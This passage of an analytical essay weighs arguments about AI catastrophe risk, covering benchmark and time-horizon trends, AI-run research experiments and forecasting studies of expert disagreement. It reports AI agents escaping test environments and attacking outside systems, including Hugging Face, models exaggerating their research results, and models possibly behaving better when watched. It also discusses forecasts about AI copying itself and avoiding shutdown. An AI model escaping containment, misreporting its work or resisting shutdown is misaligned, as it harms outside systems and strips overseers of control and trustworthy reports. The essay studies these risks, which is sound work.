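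By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were more explicit that AI is advancing quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone also finds a faster way to test drugs. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. This is a more specific claim about what AI lacks than most critics make, and it is partly about how fast AI is improving at each kind of task.

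Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that making them bigger won't fix this. He also expects human-level AI to develop gradually rather than appear on a particular day. Engineers could then, he thinks, make weak systems safe before building strong ones, much as they improved jet engines over decades, and could use well-behaved AI systems to stop badly behaved ones.

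Gary Marcus has argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because people are resourceful, genetically varied and spread across the planet. Reaching the 2022 tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors would require the death of more than 99.9999% of the world's eight billion people. A disaster that spared one person in 10,000 would leave 800,000 survivors, but it would still far exceed the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. Marcus's argument is therefore a strong objection to warnings of extinction but hardly weakens warnings of mass death. It is also more convincing for a single event, such as a pandemic, than for hostile AI systems that keep operating after an initial attack and could look for survivors.

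### How fast is AI improving?

In March 2026 a critic could have pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, as evidence of AI's limits. At its launch, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software. Part of the higher score therefore came from the software around the model, but anyone using a model for a real purpose can adapt the software too. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the same month.

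Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on such tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on one set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030, and that a model reached it shortly after the survey closed. But a commenter pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

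All these tests have checkable answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning to raise a model's scores. That method is harder to use when success is difficult to define or takes years to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Rapidly rising test scores are therefore good evidence that AI will soon do well on other checkable problems, but weaker evidence about anything else.

The best-known measure of the overall trend is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, the non-profit evaluator that studied Anthropic. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long the AI can work alone, and that nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

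In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and Cotra decided her forecast was much too conservative. METR's estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of its tasks were long enough to test such a model properly (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

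The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026), while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The table extends the trend from February 2026 at both rates to show when a model would have an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours.

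| Time horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (low end of the interval) | Early 2031 | Late 2028 |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | Mid-2030 | Summer 2028 |
| 66 hours (high end of the interval) | Late 2028 | Autumn 2027 |

Because the trend is exponential, even if Opus 4.6 can only complete tasks half as long as METR estimated, the projected date would be only four to seven months later. AI's current inability to manage a long project is therefore weak evidence about what it will be able to do in 2036, provided that the trend continues and measures something that matters, both of which critics have questioned.

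### Does the trend measure the right thing?

Much of the criticism concerns the figures for how long tasks take people, on which the whole scale depends. METR measured these times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for such uncertainties. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

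In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and some of the past growth in time horizons overstates the growth in ability. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length, so the finding doesn't mean the trend is about to slow down.

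A bigger worry is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of a professional's work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the time horizons he extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's systems reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

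Yet *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the same systems did 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They fail quite often at short tasks even though they succeed fairly often at long ones. That is good enough for a researcher who can check the results and throw away the failures, but it would be a severe handicap in a plot to seize power, where one mistake might expose the plan. A 20-step plan works about 1% of the time if each step has an 80% chance of success, and 82% of the time if each step has a 99% chance.

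Naam's comparison is less damaging to METR than the title of his essay suggests. He converted scores on an index of many benchmarks into time horizons, so he tested an extrapolation rather than METR's own measurements. He also acknowledges critics who say that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google, or that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. His most important finding is that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, it will support the argument from present limits. But the finding covers four months at one company, and researchers may have given the AI harder work as it improved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described this happening in September, with agents taking on more complex tasks and succeeding at them more often.

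METR has started to address the problem. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that performance on some tasks is still improving exponentially, but models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

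### Can AI do AI research?

Hubinger fears that AI will take over the work of improving AI, which could speed up all these trends. The best evidence that AI can't yet do this work comes from two experiments.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

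The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven colleagues who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But their judgement was poor. They came up with ideas much like the human researchers', then abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying something new.

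These AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later considered most serious. If AI can reliably recognise poor research, developers could use its verdicts as a reward in training, and AI might quickly gain the judgement it now lacks. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers were bad and the AI reviewers might have rejected any paper.

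Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped to run the experiment, also already expected slow change. However, the team published the reviews for others to check, and a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. With 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also exaggerated their results, so a person would have had to check everything. Newer models that had probably read about the human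 method during training still couldn't match it, so the difficulty wasn't only a lack of ideas. Owen and Bye nevertheless describe progress as exceptionally fast, and say recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

Newer models have the same weakness in less demanding work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

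Inside the leading companies, however, AI already seems to be speeding up research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes most of the increase to AI. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. OpenAI says it already has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and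 decide which results to pursue.

AI can double the speed of research even if it lacks judgement. Suppose engineering takes up 60% of a research project, and choosing ideas and judging results takes the other 40%. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the whole project takes 46% as long as before, so its speed more than doubles. But even instant engineering would make the project only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still have to choose the ideas and judge the results. A doubling of speed therefore doesn't show that runaway self-improvement has begun. The limit would disappear, though, if AI learned to judge research well, and nobody has shown that this will take ten years rather than two.

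An AI takeover in the next few months looks very unlikely, because the best public models still can't reliably do an ordinary employee's work. This is much weaker evidence against a takeover by the end of the decade, and very weak evidence against one by 2036. A sceptic could reasonably put the chance of catastrophe well below Hubinger's figure, but would need other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone or the chance that people will intervene.

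### Ability, use and power to do harm

The two sides are often arguing about different things: what AI can do in a test, how much people use it, and how much irreversible harm it could cause.

The argument from slow adoption is mainly about how AI is used. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite average economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. This is good evidence against claims that AI has already transformed the economy. But they concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can immediately start using a system that a hospital may need years to approve and train its staff to use. Their case against catastrophic misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares.

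AI use can also grow quickly in a few places while staying low elsewhere, and the places that matter most for recursive self-improvement are the AI companies themselves. Udinmwen reports that some of OpenAI's researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for AI agents. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any customer could adopt them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, goes further and disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly anywhere. Even if hospitals and law firms do adopt AI slowly, that wouldn't prevent an accident inside an AI company.

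People who warn about AI risk make the opposite mistake when they treat a test score as a measure of power. Being able to prove a famous theorem doesn't give a model control of a factory, a bank account or an army. To cause irreversible harm, it would need access to such things, or people willing to act for it, and it would have to overcome everyone who tried to stop it.

### Could limited AI cause a catastrophe?

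The argument from present limits assumes that a catastrophe requires whatever AI lacks. That may be true of only some routes to disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes three: people could misuse AI, AI systems could pursue the wrong goals, or harm could build up as society comes to depend on AI. An AI system that helps someone design a pathogen doesn't need the judgement to write a good research paper, or long-term plans of its own, because the person misusing it supplies the plan.

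Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack requires more than information. Attackers also need materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text, and governments can make each of these harder to get. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of acquiring the knowledge, then a 20% chance of obtaining the materials and a 20% chance of producing the weapon. Its overall chance of success is 0.4%. If AI raises the first figure to 50%, the overall chance rises fivefold, to 2%. If better screening of orders then halves the chance of obtaining the materials, the overall chance falls to 1%. In this example, even a narrow AI increases the danger, but screening removes much of the increase without any change to the AI.

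Limited AI could therefore cause terrible harm, but the case that it could cause a global catastrophe is stronger than the case that it could cause extinction. Most attacks would also fall far short of killing 800 million people, and few attackers want to kill everyone. Gradual harm could be permanent without killing anyone, for example if AI helped a dictatorship stay in power forever, but it is less likely to happen soon. The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies between sources. Grey and Segerie use the word for events that *affect* about 10% of humanity, including mass unemployment, whereas the forecasting studies count deaths.

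### Would there be time to intervene?

LeCun's expectation of gradual progress leads to a common reply, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to this argument, AI would have to pass through several stages before it could cause an existential catastrophe, and people could notice the danger and stop it at each stage.

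If the checkpoints are independent, even mediocre ones give strong protection. With five of them, each with an 80% chance of stopping a dangerous development, the chance that all five fail is about 1 in 3,000. But a single cause could make them all fail. If there is a 10% chance that competition between companies and countries, such as the rivalry Coxon described, leads people to ignore every checkpoint, the chance of failure is at least 10%, however many checkpoints there are.

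A checkpoint also works only if the people who could act on it can see the evidence. Encouragingly, OpenAI now publishes figures on how well its agents do real research, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal work. But most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion is still secret, and the best models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. Earlier in 2026, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were no longer hard enough for the models.

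People also need enough time to respond. If AI progress doubles in speed, six years of warning become three. California needed two attempts to pass even a law as modest as SB 53. LeCun's comparison with jet engines also depends on small failures coming before big ones. Engineers could learn from plane crashes because each one left most people unharmed. The Hugging Face attack was useful because it was a small failure, but nobody can guarantee that every dangerous ability will first appear in an accident that people can survive.

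The prospect of intervention is a good reason to lower an estimate of the risk only if somebody does intervene. If everyone relaxed because they thought society would have time to act, nobody would act. Kapoor and Narayanan avoid this mistake by calling on governments to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids now, without waiting for proof that AI will attack them. They admit that the American government has done little of this so far, because it is bad at ordinary policymaking that requires many agencies to work together. That is a reason to doubt it would act quickly at a checkpoint.

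## What evidence would tell the opposing views apart?

Much of the argument about AI's limits starts from test results that both sides accept. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy hold nearly opposite views on how dangerous AI is, but they agree about the current state of the technology, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) traces their dispute to whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could help people recover if something goes badly wrong.

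### Forecasts and causes

Koçak and her co-authors applied the same method to episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features long interviews, many of them with scientists and technology executives. Language models broke each guest's argument into premises and sorted these into claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and value judgements. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

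The models then compared pairs of arguments, one optimistic and one pessimistic. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For these pairs, the models looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled all their other disagreements.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
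| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Forecasts and causes account for two-thirds of the root disagreements, and present facts and definitions make up the rest. Guests talked about present facts more than anything else, but disagreed about them only half as often as that would suggest. The most common pessimistic story was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Optimists most often replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, and some added that AI would lack the drives that could make it dangerous because it is designed rather than evolved.

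Values may matter more than the table suggests, because speakers often leave them unstated. Across all the AI topics in the interviews, about three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had to supply. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they didn't check the later step of identifying where two arguments disagree. The method can evidently detect clashes of values, though, since these accounted for a third of all disagreements in arguments about AI companions.

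A bigger limitation is that all the guests came from one podcast. Its host mostly invites people who like to discuss science and technology, and a sample of legislators or campaigners might disagree about different things. Koçak and colleagues also counted arguments without judging whether any were sound.

### Eight weeks of debate

If the two sides disagree mainly about forecasts and causes, it seems they should be able to persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find out whether they can. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. For eight weeks the participants read background material,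 argued online and held regular video calls with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

Hardly anyone adopted the other side's view. The median sceptic began with a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments.

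Misunderstanding doesn't explain the failure very well, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. The definition of catastrophe explains only a little more. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting a million years, but not a world in which AI holds power permanently and people survive. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on it confusing. But when the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two sides' medians were still 32% and 1%.

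The groups came much closer when they looked further ahead. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group put the chance of severe harm from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 40% over the next thousand years, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Many of these sceptics therefore accepted that AI could become dangerous but thought it would take centuries.

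The two groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. Sceptics thought extinction would require a long chain of things to go wrong, which rarely happens, while worried participants thought the same about survival and things going right. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps, and the worried group distrusted base rates for something as new as advanced AI. No fact about AI in the next few years will settle which way of reasoning is better, although a run of successful forecasts might help.

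The project had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so these figures don't represent experts or superforecasters in general. The project is more useful for what the participants said would change their minds.

### The search for cruxes

A *crux* is a question whose answer would bring opposing sides closer together or change a decision. To find one, researchers can use conditional forecasts, asking a person how likely an event is by 2030 and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers and the person's overall estimate of the risk, they can calculate the risk she implicitly assigns if the event doesn't happen. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests going further by borrowing another person's whole set of linked questions and filling in one's own probabilities to see the resulting estimate.

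The Forecasting Research Institute also tried conditional trees, branching diagrams of probabilities in which experts link early events to later ones. The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled general forecasters. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put ten questions to the public.

The participants and organisers of the 2023 debate proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives some of the results, with each figure showing a group's median. The figures in a row don't always fit together exactly, because the median forecast can come from a different person on each question.

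| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens / doesn't | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
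| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The question about copying and avoiding shutdown was expected to reduce disagreement the most. It ranked first among questions due by 2030 for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a worried participant and a sceptic. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. Most of that would come from worried people becoming less worried if evaluators found nothing by 2030. A positive finding would make the median sceptic ten times more worried, but sceptics thought it very unlikely.

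The question about alignment researchers would widen the disagreement. If the researchers didn't become more optimistic, worried participants would become more worried, while most sceptics wouldn't care either way. Sceptics would learn most from other superforecasters changing their minds. It's reasonable to treat the opinions of people one trusts as a clue to what they have seen, but if people in both camps wait for others on their own side to change their minds first, both camps may keep their current views.

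The mathematics question now has an answer, since the list included the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped to prove. The sceptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the worried group had, and neither group expected it to change their estimates much. They were considering results by 2030 and spent only about ten minutes on the question, so an answer in 2026 might have impressed them more. Still, anyone who now cites the proof as a sign of approaching extinction should explain why neither group in 2023 thought it would be one.

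Several other popular topics were equally unhelpful. Neither American economic growth averaging 4% a year nor a law requiring tests of AI before its release would have moved the median member of either group. World economic growth above 15% in a single year before 2070 would matter to most participants, but ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Some in the optimistic group reasoned that humans must be controlling AI well if they can get so much useful work out of it.

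People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. One question described two disasters caused by AI, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second ten times as large. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if both happened. When participants had about an hour for a nearly identical question, the median was 17%. Worried participants had also often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but growing political attention was the main reason they gave for lowering those estimates.

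### How a crux can come true without ending the dispute

An example shows why evidence rarely ends the argument. Suppose a worried forecaster and a sceptic agree that it would matter if AI could run whole research projects without human direction by 2030.

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI can do this by 2030 | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Risk of catastrophe if it can | 30% | 1% | 30 |
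| Risk of catastrophe if it can't | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Overall risk | 20% | 0.19% | 105 |

The worried forecaster's overall risk is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%, or 20%. The sceptic's is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.19%. If AI reaches the milestone, the sceptic's estimate rises about fivefold, to 1%, and the ratio between the two estimates falls from about 105 to 30, which is still a large disagreement.

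Whether the forecasters are closer also depends on how one measures the gap between them. In percentage points, the gap grows from about 20 to 29 if AI reaches the milestone and shrinks to about 10 if it doesn't. Percentage points are more useful for comparing the expected number of deaths, while ratios are more useful for judging how surprised each forecaster would be by a catastrophe.

In this example, the two forecasters disagree mainly about what would happen *after* AI could do research by itself. If the sceptic accepted the worried forecaster's 50% chance of reaching that milestone and changed nothing else, her estimate of the overall risk would rise only to 0.55%, still 36 times lower than 20%. Better forecasts of AI progress can't resolve this disagreement, but experiments on how such systems behave might.

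An undecided reader can learn more from the milestone than either forecaster, even though neither forecaster wins over the other. If she thinks each is equally likely to have the right model of the world, her estimate of the risk is the average of theirs, about 10%. The worried forecaster thought the milestone five times as likely as the sceptic did. If AI reaches it, the reader should therefore favour the worried forecaster by 5 to 1, and her estimate rises to about 25%. If AI misses it, her estimate falls to under 4%.

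Testing the views against a near-term milestone only works if a forecaster who is right about the milestone is also more likely to be right about the danger. That link can't be taken for granted, because forecasters' short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk. The result deserves more weight when the forecaster derived both predictions from the same explanation of how AI works.

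### What both camps expect before 2029

*AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade or so, far sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for firm disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. That November, they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

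Both teams expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but agreed that at the end of 2029 it might still be unable to reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. They thought "strong AGI" (AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply) would probably not arrive before 2029, and they expected AI to spread through the economy fairly gradually until it arrived. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

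The two teams' agreement doesn't make them right. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and that forecast already looks too cautious, at least for mathematics.

The statement also means that much AI news can't favour either camp. A record benchmark score and an embarrassing chatbot mistake each fit both views. The table lists observations that could better distinguish the two views. The predictions are reconstructed from each camp's general arguments, and individuals within a camp will differ.

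| What to watch up to about 2030 | Those who expect danger soon predict | Those who expect slow change predict | What would embarrass the first camp | What would embarrass the second camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI-run research | Progress keeps accelerating as AI takes over choosing and judging experiments | Progress speeds up, then runs into limits such as human judgement and real-world data | AI does nearly all the research, but progress is no faster than in 2026 | Progress becomes many times faster with hardly any people involved |
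| Adoption | Gradual at first, then abrupt once AI can do whole jobs | Gradual throughout, because organisations change slowly | AI can do nearly every job for years, but employers barely use it | Employers hand over most office work within a year or two |
| Misconduct as models grow more capable | It continues and becomes harder to detect or stop | It continues, but ordinary security contains it | It almost disappears, even in tests that models can't recognise | Agents repeatedly defeat competent security with all safeguards on |
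| Harm events | Harm grows, and more of it comes from AI acting on its own | Most harm comes from misuse and human error | Highly capable agents work everywhere for years without serious incident | AI acting on its own causes a disaster, then a larger one |
| Society's response | Competition stops companies and governments from acting in time | Accidents lead to effective precautions | Rival companies quickly stop a dangerous project together, at great cost | A major disaster leads to no serious change |

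Research speed is probably the most informative row. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, calls recursive self-improvement its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, and expects it to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. The evidence so far is mixed. According to a post on the blog Second Thoughts, the AI Futures Project estimated that events had moved about 65% as fast as it predicted, but that AI had sped up AI research by only 17% of what it predicted. METR's estimate that research at Anthropic has doubled in speed supports the project's view.

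Slow adoption of AI in 2027 would do very little to distinguish the two views, because both camps expect adoption to be gradual until AI can do nearly everything. A few more years without a disaster would also be weak evidence, though a disaster would be far more informative.

### AI agents that left their test environments

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests and attacked outside systems come closest so far to a real test of the two views. Neither side disputes the basic facts, but they explain them differently.

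Someone who expects danger soon would say the agents behaved as theory predicted. They pursued a goal by means nobody had asked for and treated the restrictions on them as an obstacle. On this view, the damage was small because the agents were still fairly weak, and more capable ones might do the same thing without anyone noticing.

A sceptic can answer with Melanie Mitchell's point that, in the Hugging Face attack, the safeguards were off and the security was poor. The incidents came to light, nobody died, and developers could fix the faults. Careless companies had also let software do damage long before anyone worried about superintelligence.

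These readings differ over causes and forecasts, as Koçak and her co-authors would expect. Neither is unreasonable, and both can be partly right.

The cruxes from 2023 show that such events might change people's minds very little. The closest match is the question about a developer trying to disable an AI system that had sought power, because the definition of power-seeking included hacking without instructions. A strict judge would also have to establish that the developer tried to disable the system itself and didn't just repair the test environment. Even if the answer were clearly yes, the median sceptic's estimate would be 0.2% and the median worried participant's would be 30%, a 150-fold gap. If the answer were clearly no, the estimates would be 0.12% and about 18%, almost exactly the same ratio.

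Evidence that an AI agent could pass a stricter test, by copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, would persuade sceptics more. Leaving a test environment and breaking into another system doesn't show that an agent could do all three.

Participants may also have pictured different events. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a worried person who reads "Will an AI resist being shut down?" may imagine a system holding out against powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine something that only technically fits the wording. One sceptic thought AI might have the dangerous abilities "only barely", and that discovering them would lead people to improve safeguards. Some worried participants thought the discovery would be good news because it would mean evaluators could catch such behaviour in time.

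Suppose an undecided reader thinks there was a 90% chance of at least one escape like those in the incidents by the end of 2026 if AI is as dangerous as the worried camp believes, and a 60% chance if it isn't, because careless testing is common. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so if she started with a 20% chance that the worried camp was right, the incidents should raise it to about 27%.

Repeated experiments would provide better evidence than the incidents themselves. Researchers could give successive models the same task in a properly sealed environment, with and without the usual safeguards. If escape attempts stop whenever the safeguards are on, and stay rare as models improve, that would favour the security explanation. The worried camp's explanation would look better if more capable models tried to escape more often or found subtler ways out. The tests would also have to be ones the models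 can't recognise, since a model may behave better if it detects that it is being watched.

### Can either view absorb any result?

Each camp accuses the other of fitting any evidence to its own view. If an AI system misbehaves, the worried camp counts that as evidence of danger, and if it behaves well, they may say that it is hiding its intentions. Those who see AI as a normal technology can count weak AI as support for their view, and if AI turns out to be powerful, they can say that society will still need decades to adopt it.

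Probability theory requires a person's present estimate to equal the average of the estimates she would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. In the invented example, 30% and 10% average to 20%. A forecaster who would become more worried if a model tried to escape must therefore become less worried if it didn't. If neither result would change her estimate, she can't cite either as support.

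The rule also limits how much anyone can learn from an event they expected. If someone put the risk at 20% and was 95% sure that agents would escape during testing, an escape can't justify raising her estimate above about 21%. She may claim credit for the prediction, and other people may trust her more because of it, but she shouldn't say both that she expected the escape and that it transformed her view of the danger. A sceptic who thought an escape very unlikely should either change her estimate or explain why escapes have no bearing on the risk, preferably with reasons she wrote down before one happened.

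By this standard, both camps are open to evidence. In the 2023 project, the median worried participant said that a convincing theoretical solution to alignment would lower their estimate of the risk to 2%. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1.3% after two AI disasters of increasing size. These commitments have weaknesses, because experts chosen by the worried side would decide whether alignment was solved, and even after two disasters the sceptics would be far less worried than the other group was at the start.

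Some people outside the project have also said what would count against their views. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a detailed scenario gives people specific hypotheses to discuss. When the scenario was published, three of its authors gave medians for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031, and by the time of the joint statement these had become 2030, 2035 and 2033. Forecasters should move their dates when progress is slower than they expected, but if the dates moved back a year every year, the forecast could never fail. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute that has warned about superintelligence for many years, sets a rough outer limit. Its author would be much more hopeful if humanity reached 2050 without a huge AI disaster and without having handed the planet over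 to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a clearer commitment in Asterisk, where they accepted that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. But they also regard AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings, which could let them deny that it had arrived. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that the word "normal" already covers too much, because Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. The joint definition of strong AGI helps because an outsider could check whether AI does nearly everything that people do, faster and more cheaply.

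The two teams said they were working together on measurements that would show which future is coming. These will be most useful if each team publishes its forecasts before seeing the results and lets someone else judge the forecasts. For the escape experiments, each team could state how often it expects the next three generations of models to try to escape, with safeguards on and with them off. Publishing a forecast would also make it harder for a team to dismiss the results as irrelevant later.

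## How should decisions be made while the probabilities are disputed?

Governments and AI companies have to decide what to do long before anyone can check how accurate the forecasts are. Engineers face the same problem with accidents that have never happened. They usually use *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which they break the accident into steps, estimate each step from data or expert judgement, and publish the uncertainty along with the result. This method shows which steps the doubts concern, though it can't settle whether a probability of AI catastrophe means anything.

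### How engineers estimated the chance of a meltdown

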